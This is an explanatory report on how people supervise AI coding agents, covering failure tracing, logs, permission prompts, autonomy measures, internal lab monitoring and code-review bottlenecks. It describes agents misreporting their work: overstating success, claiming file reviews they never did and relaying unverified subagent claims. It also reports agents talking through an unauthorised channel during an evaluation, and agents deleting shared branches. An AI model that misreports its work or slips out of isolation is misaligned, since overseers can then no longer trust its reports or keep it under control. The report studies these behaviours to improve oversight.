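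In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) warn that a method can score well just because the labeled failures tend to fall at the same point in a run. On several sets of customer-service runs, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, because most of the agents had given up and the convention was to label the step where they did. DeFA's result on Who&When can't come from guessing a fixed position, because always naming the first, middle or last step scores at most 16% on either part of that dataset.

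Many failures have no single step that made them unavoidable. Among 198 failed attempts to fix real software bugs, replaying the run confirmed such a step in only 7.6%, probably because an agent can undo a bad edit at any time before it stops. Several mistakes can also contribute to one failure. In another collection, 81% of 143 runs had more than one labelled error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows for experts who reasonably disagree about the cause.

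A supervisor has to notice a failure before anyone can trace it, and the passing tests gave the shop owner no reason to look. Naagarajan and Streif tested automatic detectors for such silent failures. If 5% of runs fail and their main detector is allowed to flag 10% of successful runs, three out of four of its alerts are false. They recommend using it to decide which runs a person should review first.

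### What logs, plans and handoffs leave out

A log needs to include what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Chen and colleagues recorded both for 220 failed runs of three systems, including a coding agent. With the full logs and a description of the system, an agent that searched the log found the responsible component in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description, it found the component in 54% and the step in 17%. Chen and colleagues also judged that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset can't be reliably traced from its logs, which contain only the agents' output.

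In the web shop example, the harness may have summarised the conversation between steps 1 and 3 and dropped the owner's rule from the planner's context window. If the log contains only the planner's task, it would look as though the planner had ignored the rule. The owner would need to fix the summarising, because a better planner couldn't have followed a rule it never received.

Even a log with full inputs doesn't show what would have happened if a step had been different. Chen and colleagues let an agent rerun parts of the failed runs to test its guesses about the cause, which raised the share of steps it identified correctly from 30.3% to 33.3%. The owner could also test her guess by restoring her rule to the task and running the worker again. If the passwords disappear from the log, she has good evidence that leaving the rule out mattered, though one rerun can also succeed by luck.

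Logs are also too long to read in full, as Lin's team found at Cursor, and they may include only the messages that the harness delivers. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that agents meant to be isolated in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

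Plans are much shorter, and a supervisor can check them before any agent writes code. The shop owner could have compared three requirements with the planner's task list in a few minutes. Planners and similar coordinating agents caused 18% to 29% of the failures that Chen and colleagues studied. Early planning mistakes are worth catching in the plan because they are hard to find later. In Magentic-One, a system with a central planner, automatic tracing found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. But a plan records only what the planner intended, so the owner can't use it to check whether the workers followed it, and it may be out of date if the planner changed course.

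Handoffs can fill some of that gap, but in the web shop the worker had done its task as assigned, so it had no deviation to report. Even a complete and honest handoff could give the owner no hint of a problem unless it happened to mention that the log contains whole requests.

### Whether agents' reports match their work

The supervisor of a large team mostly reads summaries, and these are often inaccurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. A report with an unsupported claim can still describe a good change, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the work was bad.

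Yang and colleagues examined 339 agent claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to set up a database and reported that this ensured the necessary tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, so a list of edited files would have seemed to confirm its report.

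Reviewer agents can also claim checks they never made. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payment service. All the files fitted into the models' context windows. Agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if just one line unique to it reached the agent. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap, so over half of all reviews were misleading about what the agent had read. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

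In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents that had to delegate covered more of the files, but when their reviews were incomplete, a large majority were still misleading. The main agent may miss a gap if it relies on a subagent's account. Anthropic acknowledges, in a document Smyth and colleagues quote, that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

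Misreporting is less common on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and coding tools on short tasks in small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut. Most combinations had no runs out of 12 in which they took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and two had two such runs each. The reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests required much more reading, which gave agents more opportunity to skip something. A system that reports honestly on a small trial may not do so on a large project.

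Agents' admissions of failure are more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build or improve other agents, compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. A supervisor with little time should therefore focus on the tasks that agents call finished, and can start by checking whether the tests ran on the final version of the code.

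Software can do some of this checking if it has the logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into separate claims and looks for evidence of each in the logs. It scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms. The underlying model scored about 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They designed the detector around their own definitions and labelled the test reports themselves, so it may do less well elsewhere. The detector also wouldn't have caught the web shop leak if the planner had reported only that the agents had finished every task and all the tests had passed, because both statements were true.

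## How long people let agents run before stepping in

Cursor's browser agents ran for about a week without intervention, and the agents on the Bun port worked through a night while the team slept. In everyday use of Claude Code, however, most stretches of work between human messages last less than a minute, though a few last far longer. People also differ in whether they approve single actions, approve a plan or only watch.

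### Forty-five seconds and forty-five minutes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. It measures running time in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. Someone who sends the agent 50 messages a day would see a turn that long about once every 20 days. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because many new users joined and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

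These figures don't separate single agents from teams, so a 20-minute turn could contain 20 minutes of work by one agent or more than three hours of combined work by ten subagents running in parallel. The figures cover only interactive sessions, so they don't apply to agents that a script keeps restarting, as Carlini's did. They also don't show whether the user followed every command during a long turn or was away.

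Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues that the longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump with each new model, so something besides the models must have been changing, such as users' trust. It also cites METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing that figure directly with turn length, because it measures how long a person needs, not how long the model runs. If half of the attempts at such long tasks fail, a supervisor also has good reason to check in early. Anthropic has a financial interest in longer runs, because it sells the tokens they use.

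In a later analysis of about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half a working week, so how they supervise it is now a large part of how they work.

### Agents that stop within ten steps

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners in many fields who build agents for real use, seems to show more caution. In the survey, 68% of production agents can run at most ten steps before they need input from their user.

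Respondents chose from a list that went from "four or fewer" steps through tens, hundreds and thousands to no limit. They had already said who the system's main user was, and the possible answers included other AI agents and ordinary software. Some of the systems that stop within ten steps may therefore be waiting for another program, so the 68% is an upper limit on the share that stop for a person.

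The survey and the Claude Code data conflict less than they seem to. If a step takes five seconds, the median turn of 45 seconds has nine steps, so a typical Claude Code turn would also stay within ten. A 45-minute turn would have 540 steps, but such long runs are in the tail of the distribution, which a survey about typical limits barely covers.

The two sources also count different things. The survey counts systems, so an agent that handles ten requests a day has the same weight as one that handles a million. Anthropic counts turns, so its figures mostly reflect the people who use the tool most. The survey covers how many steps designers allow a system to run, while Anthropic measured how long agents did run. A system with no limit may still stop after three steps because it has finished the job.

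Software is also an unusual field, so agents could run for very long periods in coding and only briefly nearly everywhere else. Software accounts for nearly half of all tool calls on Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies use its models. A programmer can run the code, compare versions and undo a change before anyone outside sees it. When an agent answers customers, its replies reach them without that check, so its designers have more reason to make it stop early.

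Neither figure is very informative about teams, where a limit on steps becomes ambiguous. Suppose a planner may take ten steps before it has to consult a person, and each step starts a worker that may also take ten steps before reporting back to the planner. The agents could then take 110 steps before the person hears from them, or 1,110 with one more level of planners in between.

### Why people stop reading permission prompts

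By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Suppose each of the 20 tasks in the web shop's login job produces ten permission prompts, and one of the 200 is for a command that would delete the customers' orders. The owner needs 100 minutes to answer them all if she spends 30 seconds on each, but less than seven if she spends two. By the 150th prompt, she will probably have stopped reading them, because reading has hardly ever changed her answer. The dangerous request looks much like the others and arrives when she is paying the least attention.

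The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that this happens, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better test would mix some harmful requests into ordinary work and measure how often people approve them, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

People's use of the settings is better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they do so in over 40%. Part of the rise may be because the tool starts in manual mode and people take a while to find the setting. But people who found the prompts worth reading would have little reason to turn them off.

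Teams of agents make the problem worse, because each agent adds permission prompts and the supervisor has no more time to answer them. If five agents each ask for permission every two minutes, the supervisor gets a prompt every 24 seconds. With 64 agents, as in the Bun port, the supervisor would get one about every two seconds. Carlini turned the prompts off, and he probably could not have run sixteen agents around the clock with them on.

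Data from Anthropic's public API show a similar pattern. A person appeared to have some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving a long series of steps is impractical. The true percentages are probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic can't link the individual calls into sessions, so the data don't show whether a call came from a lone agent or a member of a team.

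### Do experienced users supervise less?

People who approve every action automatically may still be supervising. Anthropic found that users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

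The Decoder was less impressed, and wrote that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still intervened in only 9 turns out of 100.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to add missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

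The two groups are also hard to compare because Anthropic's post doesn't say whether refusing an action counts as an interruption. Someone who approves actions one at a time can correct the agent by refusing. If refusals aren't counted, the new users' 5% leaves out their main way of stepping in. Suppose a turn contains five approval prompts and a user refuses each with a probability of 7%, independently of the others. The user then refuses at least one prompt in 1 − 0.93⁵, or 30%, of turns. Switching to automatic approval would then remove far more interventions than the extra interruptions add. The five prompts are an assumption, and many refusals may be trivial, but this possibility is enough to leave open which group steps in more often.

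Anthropic also doesn't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Among users who have reached 750 sessions, more than half of sessions still involve some manual approval, and the rise in interruptions could come mostly from those sessions.

"Experienced" here means experienced with Claude Code, not with programming. The sample includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such people probably differed from occasional users from the start. Anthropic mentions that their rate may also be higher because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

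From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is encouraging, since stepping in less had no obvious downside. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so it would have counted faulty work that looked correct as a success.

The usage data support the claim that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. They don't establish that the total amount of supervision stays the same, or that users catch as many faults as before. To test whether they do, researchers would have to plant faults in the agents' work, give it to new and experienced users, and count how many faults each group finds.

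The agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful only if the agent detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic admits that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. In a team of agents, a worker's question may never reach a person, because workers report to a planner.

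### Approving actions, approving a plan, or watching

Approving each action works best against damage from a single command. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository. Another agent tried to change the structure of a live database. A person who reads such a command before it runs can reject it. But the approval prompt shows one action at a time, and many faults are visible only when someone looks at several actions together. The shop owner could read every edit to the login code and still miss the password leak, because the edit that logs failed requests looks reasonable by itself.

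A supervisor who approves a plan instead makes far fewer decisions, and the owner could catch the missing password rule before any agent writes code. Sumner's reading of the porting guide served a similar purpose. Approving a plan suits teams better than approving actions, because the plan is about as long for sixty workers as for six.

Some evidence suggests that agents most often need people to decide on the approach. When Claude Code stopped by itself, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation for an action. The tool's design may influence this, since it has a special mode for planning. However, users can choose between two approaches more easily than they can notice what both leave out.

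An approved plan also goes out of date. Cursor's planners kept adding tasks, so a person who approved the first list would have approved only a fraction of the work. Asking for approval after every change would bring back the problem of too many prompts. A compromise would be to ask again only when the plan drops a requirement, adds an outside library or changes a decision that several workers depend on. The harness could detect a new library without using a model, but a person or a model would have to judge the other two.

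Letting agents run while a supervisor watches and can interrupt doesn't slow the agents down, because they never wait for an answer. Its value depends on how soon the supervisor notices a problem. With one agent and a median turn of 45 seconds, the user can usually check the work within a minute. At the browser swarm's peak of 1,000 commits an hour, a supervisor who took ten minutes to recognise a bad change would find about 170 later commits on top of it. Interrupting is also more useful if the supervisor can correct the work without ending the run. People at Cursor could only stop the browser run, so they had to decide whether each correction was worth losing it, whereas Sumner could change a script and let the agents redo the work.

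Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anything safer. The prompt data give some support to this, although Anthropic also has a commercial reason to argue it, since friction loses it customers. Anthropic thinks regulators should look instead at whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. That standard is harder to apply. An inspector can check whether a system requests approval, but whether someone could have intervened in time depends on what they saw and how quickly they understood it.

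The methods also work well together. On Anthropic's API, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the login job had the same share and the harness asked only about those actions, the owner would get about two prompts instead of 200, and she would probably read both. She could then spend the time saved on the plan. This works only if the harness recognises irreversible actions beforehand, and it doesn't catch reversible mistakes that nobody notices, such as the password leak before somebody reads the log.

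### What the laboratories report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic use their own agents to help develop AI models, and in September 2026 both published figures on how much these agents do without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents, grouped by how long a person would have needed to do them. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

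OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. A task counts if a person intervened even once, whether with a short hint or a complete change of direction. The figure doesn't show whether the agent would have failed without the intervention, although OpenAI writes that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks.

The finding covers only successful tasks, so it does not show that agents finish nearly half of all such tasks alone. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, and people intervene in 33 of those 60. Then 55% of the successful tasks involved an intervention, and the agents finished 27 of the 100 without help. OpenAI's text does not include the share of all attempts that succeeded without intervention.

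On the same page, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The high rate of intervention is consistent with this claim because the definition includes human direction.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Even if the researchers had done nothing but watch, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of undivided attention. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, but it doesn't report interventions separately for tasks done by one agent and tasks done by a team.

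Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement (AL0) to fully autonomous work (AL5), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

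At level AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the measured work at AL4 in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so close human direction was still the most common arrangement.

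An agent can therefore count as one that "leads" on Anthropic's scale even if a person stepped in. For example, if an agent did most of a six-hour task from a short request but needed one correction, OpenAI would count the task as having an intervention, and Anthropic's scale could still rate the agent as leading. Comparing the 26% with the "over half" doesn't show which company's agents are more independent. The index also doesn't distinguish teams from single agents, because it rates the work and not how the agents are arranged.

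Both figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit if their agents seem capable. Anthropic had its own models produce its ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. If employees mention the agent's contribution more often than their own corrections, those records will make the agent look more independent than it was.

Outsiders have begun to look at related questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how much of the work AI leads. METR had extensive access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have little means of checking METR's conclusions. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

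Anthropic's monitoring figures are more informative about supervision than the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors examined every action before it ran, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. A separate system reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, went to people.

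This is very different from a user reading a prompt and clicking. Software does nearly all of the central monitoring, and its settings determine which 50 cases a person sees. The employees who had started the agents could also step in, and may have caught much more, but Mint's account of the figures doesn't include how often they stepped in.

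## A company that asked its developers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its developers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The measure would be the number of pull requests, or proposed changes, merged per engineer per month.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which is unnamed, sells software to other businesses and pays for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It supplied records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, along with logs of who used Cursor and Claude Code, when and how much. It took no part in the analysis.

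### How output doubled

The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in the baseline period, January to April 2025, and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The officer's target counted merged changes and included engineers who produced nothing that month. By that count, output was 2.31 times the baseline. The company met its goal by both measures, two months early.

There is little sign that the developers split their work into smaller pieces, which is one way to meet such a target. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Some of the added lines may come from wordier code, though, and He and colleagues couldn't measure how much useful work was done.

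AI's contribution to the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. By this measure, output rose about 12% at first and kept growing with use, reaching 46% above its earlier level by April 2026. But developers chose when and how much to use AI, and those with more work to do may have used it more. A stricter method, which compares users only with developers who hadn't started yet, estimates an average gain of about 18%, which could be due to chance.

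For the reviewers, the cause made no difference. They had far more to check whoever or whatever had written it.

### Who checked the changes

The company's developers proposed 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Changes per developer grew 2.09 times, so the number of active developers must also have grown about 1.5 times (3.1 divided by 2.09). The ratio of reviewers to developers therefore stayed about the same, and the load rose because each developer was proposing twice as many changes.

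| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in changes without human review, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 at the end of the period. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

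The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without writing anything, roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra load with quick approvals, much as Claude Code users come to accept permission prompts without reading them. A silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found no problems, and an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious comments. But the changes had become larger, which should have given people more to comment on.

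Delays grew in 2025 until one change in ten took more than about 66 hours to get from the first commit to the end of review, and then they eased. Among changes that received a human comment, that threshold rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company regained its overall speed because fewer changes went through careful review. Late in the period, it also began to let AI tools approve some changes automatically.

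Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. He et al. interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with these changes, since they drew about 9% more comments without going through more rounds of revision. The delay could equally mean that changes waited longer for busy reviewers to return to them. The records include only elapsed time, not time spent reading, so they can't be used to determine whether people read each change less carefully.

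### A queue with fixed capacity

Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for code review. Its developers propose 200 changes a week, and each takes half an hour to review, so the reviewers just keep up. Then the number of changes doubles to 400 a week.

If the reviewers still spend half an hour on each change, they finish 200 a week and another 200 pile up. After ten weeks, 2,000 changes are waiting, and a new one waits ten weeks for review. To avoid a backlog, the reviewers can spend only 15 minutes on each. If the changes also grow from 35 lines to 61, as the median did at this company, they would have to read about three and a half times as fast as before.

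Delays begin before the reviewers run out of capacity, because changes don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, a change takes on average

1 / (μ − λ)

weeks to get through, where λ is the number of changes arriving per week and μ is the number the reviewers can handle. With 200 arriving and a capacity of 250, that is a fiftieth of a week, or less than an hour of working time. With 240 arriving, it is a tenth of a week, or four hours. A 20% increase in changes makes the average wait five times as long.

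By the summer, Bun's team had a backlog of thousands of open pull requests from agents. The company that He and colleagues studied instead mostly handled the extra output by no longer having people review every change, which made its queue look healthy. Anyone monitoring such a company should therefore track both waiting times and the share of changes that people still review.

### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

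The share of changes that developers merged stayed about the same, and the share that they later reverted (undid) fell slightly, if anything. AI-labelled changes were at least as likely as others to be accepted, and less likely to be reverted. One could conclude that the company had been wasting its reviewers' time and that AI review was good enough.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it depends on the reviewers whose care is in doubt. A reviewer who approved every change without reading it would produce a high merge rate. A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing the fault with another one. When AI makes repairs easier, people may revert less often even if there are more faults.

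The merge and revert rates can hold steady while checking gets much worse, as an invented example shows. In a normal month, developers propose 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. Reviewers reject 30 of the faulty changes and the other 20 reach users, after which the team reverts 10. When output doubles, 100 of 2,000 changes are faulty. The hurried reviewers reject 40 of these and let 60 through. The team reverts 20, repairs some of the others and doesn't notice the rest. The merge rate has gone from 97% to 98% and the revert rate is still about 1%, but three times as many faulty changes reach users.

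Even if the revert rate accurately measures faults, a constant rate on 3.1 times as many changes means about three times as many faults. Whether the users were worse off depends on how much they gained from the additional features and fixes.

He and colleagues call these measures coarse and short-term, and say they miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They therefore also checked how often developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week of merging a change. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after others. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they may have just been busier. This test can't detect much, because developers open a bug fix within a week of almost half of all changes, whether or not the fix is related. It also covers at most two weeks after a merge, and the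 password leak in the web shop took two months to surface.

For better evidence, the company could trace each serious fault that reached users to the change that caused it, count these faults for at least six months, and compare changes that people had reviewed with ones they hadn't. That comparison is fair only if the company picks the changes for human review at random, because otherwise people will probably get the riskier ones. A company could do this with changes where a mistake would do little harm.

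A method that takes less work is to have experienced developers review a random sample of merged changes again, without hurrying. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a similar exercise, in which maintainers, the people in charge of a project's code, judged agents' solutions that had already passed automated tests and would have rejected many of them. But maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference solutions used as a baseline, so they evidently reject a good deal of acceptable code too. A second review therefore needs a comparison group, such as changes merged before the surge.

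### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same kind of bottleneck across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Together, the tools raised the number of commits by 180%, projects a developer worked on by 50% and releases (versions published for others to use) by 30%.

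The first and last of these figures cover different tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because such agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30% but still much higher.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

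[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. The estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, twice as much code yields 21% more output at the next stage, and unlimited code yields only 26% more. Doubling the code doubles output only if human effort doubles too.

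The model assumes that AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it. The company in the other study didn't treat it that way, since it merged many changes that nobody had reviewed. And because Demirer and colleagues got their value of σ by fitting the model to the drop from code to releases, the good fit can't rule out other causes of that drop. There are several:

- AI may write more code for the same result. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% but pull requests by only 65%.
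- A team that publishes a version every month may go on doing so and put more into each one. The study counts releases, not what they contain.
- Developers may use AI for experiments that they never meant to publish.
- The analysis of releases leaves out everyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting the tool. Among Claude Code users, it covers 2,800 developers, compared with 17,346 in the analysis of commits. People whose first release came with AI's help don't count.
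- Testing, polishing and deciding what to build also take human time, and more reviewers wouldn't help with any of that.

Limited review is probably part of the explanation, because the other study found that the review queue did slow down. But that company deploys every change automatically, so it has no separate release stage where work could pile up. How much of a gain in coding reaches users may depend as much on how a company releases its software as on how fast its people can review code.

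Releasing more software doesn't guarantee more use, either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which.

### From one company to teams of agents

Neither study looks separately at systems in which a planning agent directs worker agents. He et al. know which tools a developer used but don't report how many agents worked on a change. Demirer et al. sort tools by how closely a developer follows them, not by whether agents delegate to one another. Their data also come only from public projects, so they miss most commercial software.

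He and colleagues call their results an "upper bound" because the company was keen on AI and had unusually good conditions for it. That bound applies to the gain in output with the tools of the time, and better agents could exceed it. Output rose 44% in codebases started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, so a company with mostly old code might see a smaller increase and less strain on its reviewers.

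The problem of a growing review queue does carry over to systems that plan and delegate, because it depends on how much code arrives, not on who planned it. A planner that lets one developer run ten workers increases the amount of code to check without giving anyone more time to check it. The harness can combine the ten workers' changes into one pull request. This shortens the queue, but there are just as many lines to read, and a single approval now covers all of them. Reviewer agents would relieve people only to the extent that they catch what a person would have caught. AI tools reviewed 84% of changes at this company, but that figure measures how often the tools ran, not how many faults they found.

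A supervisor can also limit the agents' output to what she has time to read. In April 2026, the company's average developer changed about 12,500 lines a month, up from about 5,200 (both figures cap the largest changes). At 400 lines an hour, reading one developer's output would take 31 hours a month, compared with 13 before. The owner of the web shop can read about 400 lines a day if she can spare an hour. If the workers produce more than that, some of the code will go unread, however good their planner is. She could have the harness hold back new tasks whenever more than a day's reading is waiting for her, which would leave some agents idle but keep the unread share of the code from growing.
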